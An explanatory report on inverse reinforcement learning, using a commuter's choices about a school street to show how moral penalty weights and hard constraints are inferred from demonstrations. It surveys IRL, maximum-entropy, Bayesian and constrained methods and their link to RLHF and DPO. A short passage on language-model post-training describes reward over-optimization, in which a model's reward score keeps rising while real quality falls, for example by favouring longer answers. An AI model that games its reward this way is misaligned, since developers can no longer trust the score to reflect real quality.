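# Inferring moral weights and constraints from human behaviour with inverse reinforcement learning

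## What is inferred when moral weights are read from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods for inferring what someone is trying to achieve from a record of what they did. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each step a system can take, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that earns the most total reward. IRL starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would account for it. When people weigh moral considerations in a choice, such as keeping a rule or sparing someone harm, the recovered reward function can include a number for each one. That number is a moral weight, which measures how much a morally relevant feature of an action or outcome counts relative to the others. A designer could put these weights into the objective of an AI system, such as a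 route planner or a self-driving car, so that it trades rules against outcomes roughly as people do.

### The driver and the school street

A driver goes to work every morning. The main road usually takes her 20 minutes. A street past a primary school takes 16, but a rule tells drivers to avoid it. Suppose that only two things matter to her, the minutes she spends and whether she breaks the rule. The reward for a trip is then

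reward = −(minutes spent) − *w* × (number of breaches)

where *w* is the unknown moral weight. Its unit is minutes: if *w* is 10, she will put up with a delay of up to ten minutes to avoid one breach.

On Monday she takes the main road, turning down a saving of 4 minutes. If she picked the trip with the higher reward, then −20 ≥ −16 − *w*, so *w* is at least 4. On Thursday roadworks stretch the main road to 31 minutes and she takes the school street, saving 15. Now −16 − *w* ≥ −31, so *w* is at most 15. These two choices place her weight between 4 and 15 minutes per breach, but 5 and 14 fit them equally well. Another choice narrows the range only if the saving on offer falls inside it. Refusing a 9-minute saving would raise the lower bound to 9, but a hundred more refusals of a 4-minute saving would leave it at 4.

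A second driver has never used the school street, although on the worst morning on record it would have saved him 15 minutes. His refusals show that *w* is at least 15, but none of his choices sets an upper limit, so 20, 200 and 20,000 all fit. A *penalty weight* like this, or soft constraint, is a finite penalty for breaking a rule, and a large enough benefit can outweigh it. His record also fits a *hard constraint*, a prohibition that no benefit can outweigh, which would rule out the school street however much time it saved. A saving of 201 minutes would outweigh a penalty of 200, but no ordinary commute offers a saving that large, so the two explanations predict the same trips. Their predictions would differ if a flood turned the main route into a four-hour detour, because a driver with the 200-minute penalty would then take the school street and one with the hard constraint still would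 not. The commuting record therefore can't help a designer choose between the two for a machine.

### The parts of the model

Most IRL work describes choices like these as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), by far the most popular framework according to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018). An MDP has *states*, the situations the driver can be in (at the junction, with the main road clear or jammed); *actions*, what she can do in them (turn or go straight on); the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action; and a *reward* for each step. It usually also has a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces rewards more the later they come, but this can be ignored for a twenty-minute drive.

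A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, such as "take the school street only when the main road is jammed". A *demonstration*, or trajectory, is a recorded sequence of situations and the actions taken in them, and the *demonstrator* is whoever produced it. A *feature* is a measured property of an action or outcome, here minutes and breaches. The reward is commonly assumed to be a weighted sum of features, and the method has to find the weights. Doubling all the weights leaves every choice the same, so one weight has to be fixed to set the scale. In the example, a minute counts as 1.

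Real problems have the same components but many more states and actions. Lecture notes for the course *CSC2626 Imitation Learning for Robotics* describe a model of route choice in Pittsburgh with more than 300,000 road segments as states and more than 900,000 turns between them as actions. Each destination defines a slightly different MDP. The model assumes that drivers' weights do not depend on where they are going, so trips across the city can be used to infer one set of weights.

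Chance is the reason for comparing whole policies and not just single trips. Say the main road is jammed one morning in five, and the driver hears about it on the radio before she reaches the junction. Three policies then have these averages per trip:

| Policy | Expected minutes | Expected breaches | Expected reward | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the main road | 22.2 | 0 | −22.2 | *w* is 15 or more |
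| School street only when the main road is jammed | 19.2 | 0.2 | −19.2 − 0.2*w* | *w* is between 4 and 15 |
| Always the school street | 16 | 1 | −16 − *w* | *w* is 4 or less |

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the expected totals in the middle columns (discounted, in their version) the *feature expectations* of a policy. When the reward is linear, these totals are enough to calculate the policy's value, which is the sum of each total multiplied by its weight.

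### Forward, inverse, and plain copying

In the forward problem, we read the table from right to left. If *w* is 10, the best policy is the one in the second row. In the inverse problem, we start with a driver who behaves as in the second row and infer that *w* lies in the interval from 4 to 15, the weights that would make that behaviour best. Arora and Doshi define the general task in the same way, as determining the reward that best explains a set of demonstrations, given an MDP with its reward missing.

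Both of these differ from copying, which uses recorded pairs of situations and actions to fit a direct mapping from one to the other, without a reward. Copying can work well while situations stay close to the recorded ones, but on the road they don't. Abbeel and Ng point out that blindly following an expert's trajectory on a highway would fail because the traffic is different each time. Small errors also compound. *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) describes a copied policy that drifts towards the side of the road, where training data are sparse, so its predictions get worse until the car leaves the road. A system that has recovered the driver's reward can use it to plan a return to the middle of the lane, even if no demonstrator ever drifted.

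The argument for inferring rewards rather than policies is mainly about this kind of transfer. Arora and Doshi note that a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless, while the reward function often carries over unchanged or needs only to be extended to the new states. If the driver moves to another town, with different streets and a different school, a table of her old turns is useless, but her weight still predicts that she will refuse a 3-minute saving and accept a 20-minute one, provided that a breach means the same to her in both places. It doesn't predict whether she would accept a 9-minute saving, because her past choices don't show whether she would.

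When the matter is moral, a further reason to infer the weight is that a designer, a regulator or the driver herself can examine a weight of 12 minutes and dispute it. A copied policy reproduces breaches and refusals alike but doesn't show how much weight a breach carries. In their work on Bayesian IRL, Ramachandran and Amir similarly distinguish between wanting to know the rewards for their own sake and wanting them only as a means of learning to act as the expert does.

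### Where the inverse problem comes from

According to *Inverse Optimization* (Ahuja and Orlin, 2001), geophysicists were the first to study inverse problems. They cannot measure the inside of the earth directly, so they infer its properties from observations such as the arrival times of seismic waves. Burton and Toint (1992), in *On an instance of the inverse shortest paths problem*, also had earthquakes in mind, but their opening example is traffic. Planners assume that drivers take the lowest-cost route, but the planners' estimate of a road's cost often differs from the cost "in the user's mind". Burton and Toint therefore take some routes that drivers use and change the planners' costs as little as possible, measured by the sum of squared changes, so that each of those routes becomes the lowest-cost one between its endpoints.

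Burton and Toint's condition is a list of inequalities, each requiring that the observed route cost no more than one alternative with the same start and finish. Monday's inequality is one of these. The list can be exponentially long in a large network, so the paper is mostly about an efficient algorithm. Many sets of costs can satisfy the list, and Burton and Toint chose the one closest to the prior estimate. If only *w* can change, a planner who guessed 2 for the school street would end up at 4, the nearest value that fits, and one who guessed 6 would keep 6. In the second case the answer is the planner's own guess, which the driver's behaviour doesn't rule out.

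Ahuja and Orlin extended the approach to linear programs in general, which minimise a weighted sum under linear limits. They proved that, under two standard measures of how far the costs have moved, the inverse of a linear program is itself a linear program, so standard solvers can handle it. Operations researchers now infer constraints as well as objectives. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in *Inverse Optimization*, define the field as taking decisions as input and finding an objective, constraints or both that make those decisions approximately or exactly optimal, so its scope includes prohibitions. Not all of this work infers something about people. One of Ahuja and Orlin's applications sets road tolls so that drivers acting in their own interest produce the traffic flow the planner wants. The mathematics is the same, but the planner is changing the drivers' costs rather than inferring them.

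In machine learning, the problem goes back to Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), which suggested it as a way to build computational models of human and animal behaviour. Russell cited older work in economics, including Thomas Sargent's 1978 estimates of firms' demand for labour and a paper by John Rust on whether people behave as the theory of optimal sequential choice requires.

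Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, then gave the first algorithms for MDPs. They began by describing every reward function for which an observed policy is optimal. For a finite set of states, with the actions labelled so that *a*₁ is the observed one everywhere, Alexander (2018), in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, gives their condition as

(*P*ₐ₁ − *P*ₐ)(*I* − γ*P*ₐ₁)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0 for every other action *a*

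*R* lists the reward of each state, γ is the discount factor, *I* is the identity matrix, and *P*ₐ holds the probabilities of moving between states under action *a*. The product (*I* − γ*P*ₐ₁)⁻¹*R* is the long-run value of each state if the demonstrator keeps acting as observed. The condition requires that, in every state, the observed action leads on average to states at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to. This is the school-street inequality applied at every junction, with future rewards included. A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies the condition, so Ng and Russell added a preference for rewards that make the observed policy clearly better than the alternatives.

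In apprenticeship learning, Abbeel and Ng changed the goal from recovering the expert's reward to performing as well as the expert, which does not require knowing the true reward. If an apprentice finds a policy that averages 19.2 minutes and 0.2 breaches, like the driver's, its expected reward equals hers whether *w* is 5 or 14. It therefore does as well as she does by her own standard, whatever that standard is. Abbeel and Ng prove that, with weights suitably scaled, an apprentice whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's also performs within ε of the expert. They state that their algorithm does not necessarily recover the underlying reward. This matters for anyone trying to infer moral weights, because a system that drives just like a conscientious person may have been built on a value of *w* that is badly wrong.

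### Why infer the weights at all?

The alternative to inferring moral weights from behaviour is for the designer to write them down. Abbeel and Ng list what a driver trades off on a highway: following distance, speed, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, a slight preference for the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. Although both could drive, neither believed he could confidently specify the weights. They report that engineers often tweak a reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. Stating the goal in English doesn't help much, since what a driver really wants may be "personal happiness", which no one can write as a function of a car's position and speed. *Apprenticeship Learning for Motion Planning with Application to Parking Lot Navigation* argues for inference on practical grounds, since it is often much easier to demonstrate a few good trajectories than to hand-engineer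 the trade-offs.

Asking people for their weights takes less work than either, but the people asked face the same problem. Few drivers could say how many minutes a breach is worth to them, and Alexander invites readers to imagine deciding exactly how much more important pedestrians are than stop signs. People's everyday choices still put bounds on these numbers, even when they can't state them.

Those bounds hold only under two assumptions. One is that the designer has listed the right features. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, use demonstrations by a driver who keeps his speed down near police cars. If the designer leaves proximity to police off the list, the same demonstrations look like a mild preference for driving slowly. In the school-street case, the driver may stay away because of speed bumps or a camera that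 issues fines. If the model includes only minutes and breaches, the designer would read *w* as respect for the rule when it would partly reflect the driver's wish to avoid the bumps or the fines. Abbeel and Ng show that when the features do not quite fit the true reward, their apprentice's performance falls only in proportion to the largest misfit. That guarantee does not extend to what the weights mean.

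The other assumption is that the demonstrator chooses well by their own values. If the driver did not know on Monday that the school street was quicker, we cannot infer anything about *w* from her staying on the main road. Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. Abbeel and Ng assumed only that the expert was "trying (without necessarily succeeding)" to behave optimally. In later methods such as the maximum-entropy model, better choices are more likely but not certain.

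A failure of either assumption can produce the same behaviour. A driver might use the school street on clear mornings, when it saves 4 minutes, but avoid it on jammed ones, when it would save 15. The first habit requires *w* to be at most 4 and the second at least 15, so no weight fits both. She may be choosing badly. Or the school street may be full of children on jammed mornings, because their parents are late too, and she is consistently protecting them in a way that a model of only minutes and breaches cannot represent.

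## How are penalty weights calculated from demonstrations?

Inequalities like Monday's work only if the demonstrator is consistent. Suppose the school street would save the driver 4 minutes on each of 100 mornings, and she takes it on 10 of them. If she always picks the better trip, the 90 mornings she avoids it imply that *w* is at least 4, and the 10 mornings she takes it imply that *w* is at most 4. So *w* must be exactly 4, which makes the two roads equally good to her. The answer would be the same if she took the school street on 90 mornings. But a driver who breaks the rule one time in ten presumably gives it more weight than one who breaks it nine times in ten, so the calculation has to account for how often the driver breaks it.

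### Matching feature counts

Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning uses feature frequencies. Their algorithm starts with an initial set of weights, computes the best policy for them, and compares that policy's feature expectations with the demonstrator's average feature counts. It then adjusts the weights to narrow the gap and repeats the process. Arora and Doshi point out that the number of demonstrations it needs depends on the number of features, not on the size of the state space, which helps in large problems.

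The driver averages 19.6 minutes and 0.1 breaches on these mornings. No fixed choice of road has those averages, so the apprentice has to mix two policies, taking the main road nine times in ten and the school street one time in ten. The mix matches her behaviour, but 4 is still the only weight that makes both policies optimal.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) objected in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that feature matching is ambiguous in two ways. Many weights make the same policy optimal, and when the demonstrator is imperfect, many different mixtures of policies match the same counts. In a city with two equally good detours around the school, a mixture that splits the trips evenly between them would match the counts as well as one that sends every trip down the same detour.

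### The maximum-entropy model

From all the probability distributions over trajectories that match the observed counts, Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, so this choice favours no route beyond what the counts require. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) also mention a justification from game theory. If an adversary picks the true distribution from those that fit the data, forecasting with the maximum-entropy distribution minimises the expected logarithmic loss.

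The derivation is short. Write τ for a trajectory, *f*(τ) for its feature counts, *f̃* for the demonstrator's average counts and *P*(τ) for the probability of the trajectory. The problem is to maximise

−Σ *P*(τ) ln *P*(τ), subject to Σ *P*(τ) *f*(τ) = *f̃* and Σ *P*(τ) = 1

with each sum running over all trajectories. The usual technique is to attach a multiplier to each condition, here θ (one number per feature) for the matching and λ for the total. Setting the derivative with respect to each *P*(τ) to zero gives

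−ln *P*(τ) − 1 + θ·*f*(τ) + λ = 0

and therefore

*P*(τ) = exp(θ·*f*(τ)) / *Z*(θ), where *Z*(θ) = Σ exp(θ·*f*(τ))

*Z* only makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multipliers θ were introduced to enforce the match, but in the solution they serve as reward weights, since θ·*f*(τ) is a weighted sum of features. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by *e*, about 2.7.

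It remains to find θ, and the natural choice is the value that makes the recorded trajectories most probable. Their average log-probability, the log-likelihood, is

*L*(θ) = θ·*f̃* − ln *Z*(θ)

The derivative of ln *Z* is Σ *P*(τ) *f*(τ), the counts that the model itself expects, so the gradient is

∇*L*(θ) = *f̃* − Σ *P*(τ) *f*(τ)

or observed minus expected feature counts. At the top of the likelihood the gradient is zero and the counts match, which was the original condition. Maximising entropy under that condition and maximising likelihood therefore lead to the same weights. When every action has a certain result, *L* has no lesser peaks on which a search could get stuck.

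### The fitting loop

The number of routes across a city grows exponentially with their length, so nobody can sum over them one by one. Ziebart and colleagues get the expected counts by sweeping through the states instead:

1. Average the feature counts over the recorded trips to get *f̃*, and start from a guess at the weights.
2. Work backwards from the destination. At each junction, add up the exponentiated rewards of all the ways of finishing the trip, turn by turn, using the totals already worked out for the junctions further on.
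3. Divide each turn's total by its junction's total. The result is the probability of taking that turn.
4. Work forwards from the origin with these probabilities to find how often the model expects to visit each road segment.
5. Multiply the visits by the features of each segment to get the expected counts, and subtract these from *f̃*.
6. Move the weights a small step in the direction of the difference, and go back to step 2 until the difference is negligible.

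The school street needs none of this machinery, but it shows what the loop does. To keep *w* in minutes, fix the weight of a minute at 1 and multiply the whole reward by the *rationality parameter*, beta, which says how reliably the driver picks the better option (at zero she chooses at random). Her log-odds of taking the school street are then beta times the difference in reward between the roads, or beta × (4 − *w*). With beta at 1 and breaches on 10% of mornings,

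4 − *w* = ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.2

so *w* is about 6.2 minutes per breach. A driver who breached on 90% of the same mornings would get 1.8. The loop reaches the same figure by trial. At a starting guess of 4, the model expects breaches on half the mornings, and the record shows a tenth. With a step size of 4, the excess of 0.4 raises *w* to 5.6, where the model expects 17%. The next rounds give 5.9 and 6.0, and the steps shrink as *w* approaches 6.2.

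Her record shows that she usually turns down a 4-minute saving, with occasional breaches. Calculating from those breaches that the weight is 2.2 minutes above the saving also requires the exponential form and a choice of beta. At a beta of 0.5, the same mornings would give a weight of 8.4 minutes. For the driver who has never used the school street, the loop never settles. Every finite *w* implies some small chance of a breach, and his record has none, so each round pushes *w* higher. Ziebart and colleagues' training procedure tends to keep weights small. A restraint of that kind would produce a finite weight, but its value would depend on how strong the restraint was.

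They tested the method on the Pittsburgh road network described earlier, using twelve weeks of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers. After discarding short, circular and noisy trips, they fitted the weights to a fifth of the remainder and predicted the other 7,403 from their start and end points. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, against 72.4% for a model that always picks the fastest route and 75.3% for an earlier method, maximum margin planning. That method fits weights so that the demonstrated route scores better than every alternative by a margin. Because they fixed the speed of interstate driving at 65 miles an hour, the other weights came out in seconds. For example, every road segment adds a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds, which counts against routes made up of many short roads. This is a penalty weight in the same sense as *w*, although it isn't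 a moral one.

### When outcomes are uncertain

The derivation above assumes that each action has only one possible result. For cases where results depend on chance, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied each trajectory's exponential by the probability of its chance events, assuming that randomness has little effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer explain that this approximation can make a trajectory with a high enough reward very probable even if it takes a lot of luck, so the model treats the demonstrator as risk-seeking.

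Suppose the school street has a level crossing, so the trip takes 10 minutes if the barrier is up and 40 if it is down, with even chances, while the main road always takes 20. The school street averages 25 minutes. A driver with no regard for the rule, choosing by average time with a beta of 1, would take it on about 7 mornings in 1,000. In the shortcut model, the 10-minute trip dominates, and the same driver should prefer the school street by about 11,000 to 1. To match her actual behaviour, the fit has to give the breach a penalty of about 14 minutes. It would therefore attribute strong respect for the rule to a driver who was only avoiding the route that was slower on average.

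*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) adapts the theory to choices made while information is still arriving. The entropy of a whole trajectory is the entropy of chance events in the environment plus the entropy of the demonstrator's choices given what she knows at the time. Maximising this sum favours actions with uncertain outcomes just because the outcomes are uncertain. The 2010 version maximises only the entropy of the choices, called the *causal entropy*, which removes what *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the "bonus entropy" of a random environment.

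In the fitting loop, only the backward sweep changes. Leaving out the discount factor, it becomes

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = reward(*s*, *a*) + average of *V* over the possible next states

*V*(*s*) = ln Σ exp *Q*(*s*, *a*), summed over the actions

and the probability of action *a* in state *s* is exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)). This is the standard calculation of an optimal policy with a "soft" maximum in place of the usual one. Chance now enters as an average inside *Q*, before the exponential, so a lucky outcome counts only in proportion to its probability, and the careless driver at the level crossing gets a *w* of 0. Without chance events the two versions agree. The gradient is still observed minus expected counts.

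Under the likelihood view, the reward also doesn't have to be a weighted sum. Gleave and Toyer show that the same loop works with any reward function that has adjustable parameters, including a neural network. The feature-matching justification then no longer applies, although they say the method still appears to work well in practice. Another drawback for inferring moral weights is that a neural network has no single parameter that represents the penalty for a breach.

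### A distribution over weights

A figure of 6.2 looks equally firm whether it rests on ten mornings or a thousand. Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, returns a probability for every candidate reward. The designer starts with a prior distribution, which expresses what she thinks plausible before seeing any behaviour, and multiplies it by the likelihood of the demonstrations:

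*P*(reward | demonstrations) ∝ *P*(demonstrations | reward) × *P*(reward)

If all values of *w* are equally plausible beforehand and beta is 1, *w* has a 90% probability of lying between about 4.9 and 9.2 minutes after one breach in ten mornings, and between 5.7 and 6.8 after ten breaches in a hundred. For the driver who has never breached, this flat prior gives no usable answer, because *w* has no upper limit and all very large values fit his record almost perfectly. The designer has to set an upper limit or favour smaller weights, and must at least record that judgement where others can see it.

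Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood can give a different moral weight from the maximum-entropy likelihood. It compares options turn by turn, with the probability of each action depending on the reward of the best continuation after it, while the maximum-entropy likelihood compares whole paths. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good routes between two points, two of which begin with the same turn. The turn-by-turn model gives the separate route a probability of one half and the others a quarter each, whereas the path model gives each a third. Suppose the separate route is the school street and the driver takes it a third of the time. Under the path model, *w* is 0. Under the turn-by-turn model, a driver indifferent to the school would take that street half the time, so this driver appears to be avoiding it, and *w* is about 0.7 minutes. On the taxi trips, the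 path model predicted slightly better, with its routes sharing 78.8% of the distance with the actual ones, against 77.7% for the best turn-by-turn variant. This is some reason to prefer the path model for route choice, though not for every kind of decision.

Calculating a full distribution over rewards takes a lot of computation. Outside small examples the calculation has no exact solution, so Ramachandran and Amir sample rewards by a random walk, and they must solve the MDP again for each candidate reward. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that researchers had shown Bayesian IRL only in relatively simple environments. The advantage of the distribution is that it shows where more evidence would help. Arora and Doshi describe an extension in which the learner asks for new demonstrations in the states where it is least certain what the expert would do.

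### Weights from optimality conditions

Inverse optimization, the older tradition of Burton and Toint and of Ahuja and Orlin, has no model of random choice. When the decision is a quantity, such as a speed, rather than a choice from a list, the analyst uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. These are equations and inequalities that an optimal solution of a well-behaved constrained problem must satisfy, and they express the idea that no small permitted change would improve the solution. The analyst puts the observed decision into them and solves for the weights.

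Take a kilometre of road past the school with a limit of 30 km/h. At speed *v* the stretch takes 60/*v* minutes. Let *w* now be the penalty, in minutes, for each km/h above the limit, and let *x* be the excess, so that *v* = 30 + *x*. The driver minimises 60/*v* + *w* *x* with *x* no smaller than zero. The KKT conditions are

*w* − 60/*v*² = μ, μ ≥ 0, and μ*x* = 0

where μ is a multiplier that can be positive only if the driver is exactly at the limit. Someone who drives at 40 has an excess of 10, so μ is zero and *w* is 60/1600 of a minute, or 2.25 seconds for each km/h. Someone who drives at exactly 30 leaves μ free, and the conditions only require *w* to be at least 4 seconds. A single observed speed above the limit thus fixes the weight precisely, which no single yes-or-no choice of road could do. Perfect compliance gives only a lower bound, as it did for the driver who never breached.

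If the objective is a weighted sum, the conditions remain linear in the unknown weights and multipliers however many features there are, so they are often easy to solve even for large problems. Inconsistent decisions are harder to handle because there may be no weights that satisfy every condition. The analyst then looks for the weights that violate the conditions least, or that leave the observed decisions closest to optimal. For the 100 mornings at the start of this section, the result is again 4, with no shortfall, because at that value the driver is indifferent between the roads and either choice is optimal. Inverse optimization is therefore a reasonable choice for decisions that someone has carefully tried to optimise, but a poor one for lapses, because the information is in how often they occur.

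### A penalty on top of a known reward

Often the designer already knows the task and lacks only the rules that people observe while doing it. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, built a method for this case called MESC-IRL. It splits the reward in two:

constrained reward = nominal reward − residual penalty

The *nominal reward* is the known task reward, which for the commuter is minus the number of minutes. The residual penalty is a weighted sum of features, and the method fits the weights using the maximum-entropy gradient with its sign reversed. If the model predicts more visits to a state than the demonstrations contain, the penalty on that state rises. Because the nominal reward stays fixed, the penalties are in its units, just as *w* was in minutes.

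Glazier and colleagues then turn each penalty into a "probability" that the action, state or feature is under a constraint. They take the standard deviation of the rewards in the nominal world and in the learned one, average the two as σ = √((σ_N² + σ_C²)/2), and compute

ζ = sigmoid((penalty − σ)/σ), where sigmoid(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

A penalty equal to σ gets a ζ of 0.5, and one twice as large gets 0.73. This conversion makes it possible to compare constraints across environments with different reward scales, but ζ measures the size of a penalty, not confidence in it as a Bayesian posterior would. A small penalty would get a low ζ even if a million demonstrations supported it, and a penalty of zero still gets 0.27.

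They tested the method on computer-generated demonstrations in a grid of 81 cells. The agent loses 4 points for a straight move, 4√2 for a diagonal move and 50 for violating a constraint, and it gains 10 for reaching the goal. In the uncertain version of the world, a random action replaces the chosen one 10% of the time. For each random grid, they placed the start and goal at least eight moves apart, coloured six cells blue and six green, and made six cells constrained. They drew ten sets of 100 demonstrations.

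Glazier and colleagues compared their method with Scobee and Sastry's 2020 method, which infers outright prohibitions, on a single grid with hard constraints and no action failures. They treated a cell as forbidden when its ζ reached a threshold. At a threshold of 0.6, their method reproduced the demonstrated trajectories about as well as the earlier one, and they judge it on par or better at avoiding false positives (inferred constraints that do not exist). Thresholds above 0.7 gave fewer false positives but a worse match to the trajectories, because the method missed real constraints. For soft constraints, they counted a false positive only when the inferred ζ exceeded the true value by more than 0.2. By that measure, the method produced almost no false positives, even with few demonstrations, both with and without action failures. In a last test, they transferred penalties learned from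 50 demonstrations on one grid to a rearranged grid. Averaged over 50 new grids, the agent with the transferred penalties learned faster and earned more reward than one that started from scratch.

These results are encouraging for finding out where people's rules apply, but they are much weaker evidence about weights. Glazier and colleagues reasonably leave out missed constraints, because no method could detect a forbidden cell that no sensible route approaches. But neither of their measures compares the estimated penalty with the true value of 50. That penalty is also worth twelve straight moves, so walking round a constrained cell nearly always gives a higher total reward than crossing it, and the demonstrations can contain few deliberate breaches from which to estimate the penalty. A penalty of 8 or 12 would have tested more strictly whether the method recovers a trade-off.

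MESC-IRL is now four years old, and Glazier and colleagues themselves noted that it did not handle continuous actions, more complex environments, or cases where the nominal reward is also unknown. The principle it adapted is still in use. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies causal entropy to models of very large populations, in which each member responds to the behaviour of the whole. Meanwhile, reward inference has found a much more prominent use in training language models.

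### Demonstrations and rewards for language models

A language model first learns to predict text. In post-training, developers adjust it towards particular abilities or manners, such as being helpful. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes post-training as an MDP whose reward is missing. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the transition adds that token to the text. Because each action has only one possible result, the 2008 trajectory model needs no causal correction here.

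A demonstration in this setting is a written answer to a prompt, preferably by someone good at the task. Most developers use demonstrations for plain copying, known as supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the answers token by token. Sun and van der Schaar also describe a way to get a reward out of them. A second network, the discriminator, learns to estimate the probability *D* that an answer came from the demonstrators and not from the model. The reward for an answer is then

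*r* = ln *D* − ln(1 − *D*)

If the discriminator gives an answer a 90% probability of coming from a demonstrator, the model receives a reward of 2.2. Training alternates between updating the model to increase its reward and updating the discriminator on the model's new answers. The resulting score measures how closely an answer resembles the demonstrators' answers, in any way the discriminator can detect.

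More often the evidence is a comparison, in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. This is easier than writing a good answer, so comparisons are cheaper to collect in bulk. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, usually by assuming that the log-odds of preferring one answer equal the difference between their rewards. This is the school-street equation with beta at 1 and two answers in place of two roads. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. If answers have probabilities proportional to exp(beta × *r*), as in the maximum-entropy model, developers can calculate the difference between two rewards from the language model's own log-probabilities, so they can train the model on the comparisons directly. Sun and van der Schaar class both methods as IRL, because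 both infer an objective from human feedback. This report, though, treats a comparison as a judgement and not a demonstration. The rater gives up nothing by preferring the more considerate answer, whereas the commuter gave up 4 minutes each time she refused the school street.

The learned reward also differs in kind from *w*. A neural network with no list of named features gives each whole answer a single number, so nobody can look up how much honesty counts against helpfulness. Sun and van der Schaar report that Luo and colleagues tried in 2025 to split such a reward into components by finding the directions in which raters' choices vary most. The leading component follows the majority's preference and the others correspond to particular attributes, but people have to work out afterwards what each one represents.

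That opacity matters because developers then train the language model to maximize the score, and past a certain point the score keeps rising while the quality it is supposed to measure gets worse. For example, raters tend to prefer longer answers, and reward models learn this preference. Many evaluators now correct for length when they compare models, but a reward model of this kind has no separate weight on length that a developer could inspect and set to zero.

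## How are hard constraints inferred?

The weights in the last section were all finite, so they don't suit rules that people treat as absolute. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) gives the example of a self-driving car that must stay clear of an accident scene whatever its destination. The paper argues that in safety-critical settings like this, an explicit set of forbidden situations is more useful than a "softened" cost. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) tries to infer such prohibitions from demonstrations.

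### Reward within a budget

ICRL starts from a *constrained MDP*, in which each step has a cost as well as a reward, and a budget limits the total cost. With *r* for the reward, *c* for the cost, α for the budget and γ for the discount factor, the best policy solves

maximise E[Σ γᵗ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ *c*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)] ≤ α

where E is the average over chance events and any randomness in the policy. Let each use of the school street cost 1, and take the driver whose main road is jammed one morning in five. With a budget of 1 she can use the school street every day. With a budget of 0.2 she does best to save it for the jammed mornings, when it gains her 15 minutes instead of 4. With a budget of 0 she takes the main road every day, because costs are never negative and even one breach would push the average above zero. A zero budget is therefore a hard constraint.

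*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls a positive budget a soft constraint, but it differs from a penalty weight because it limits how often a driver may commit a breach, not how much time a breach must save her. Suppose roadworks jam the main road every morning for a month. A driver with a penalty of 10 minutes per breach will use the school street every day, because it always saves 15. A driver with a budget of 0.2 will use it about one day in five, however much time it would save on the others.

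### A detour as evidence

If the designer knew neither the reward nor the constraint, many combinations of the two would fit the driver's record. Most ICRL methods therefore assume that the nominal reward is known, as MESC-IRL did, and infer only the constraint. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this assumption is often realistic, because most objectives are to do one task while avoiding certain other things, and the task is usually easy to write down.

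When the reward is known, a demonstrator's detour can be evidence of a constraint. Anwar and colleagues illustrate this with two bridges. The shorter route to the goal crosses the lower bridge, but the demonstrator takes the upper one because a lion is sitting on the lower. The simulator in which the learner trains doesn't include the lion, so a learner that relies only on the simulator's reward will cross the lower bridge and encounter the lion in the real world. A learner that has also seen the demonstrator's detour can infer that the lower bridge is off limits, though not why.

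The inference depends on an accurate nominal reward. If the commuter takes the main road because it passes a bakery, and the designer's reward counts only minutes, the method will wrongly mark the school street as forbidden. The method also doesn't separate prohibited behaviour from infeasible behaviour. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count both as constraints and give the example of a car that a speed limit keeps below 100 km/h and a weak engine keeps from accelerating faster than 4 m/s². A robot may need to respect both limits for safe control, but only obeying the speed limit is evidence of the driver's regard for rules.

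### The most likely prohibition

Scobee and Sastry start from the maximum-entropy model. A constraint *C* removes some trajectories and leaves the relative odds of the rest unchanged. For *N* demonstrations the likelihood is

*P*(demonstrations | *C*) = Π exp(β*R*(τ)) · 1[τ respects *C*] / *Z*(*C*)ᴺ

where the product runs over the demonstrated trajectories τ, β is the rationality parameter, and the bracket is 1 if the trajectory respects the constraint and 0 if it does not. *Z*(*C*) is the sum of the exponentiated rewards of all the trajectories that remain allowed. Since the reward is fixed, *C* can raise the likelihood only by making *Z* smaller, which means forbidding trajectories that the model expected and nobody took.

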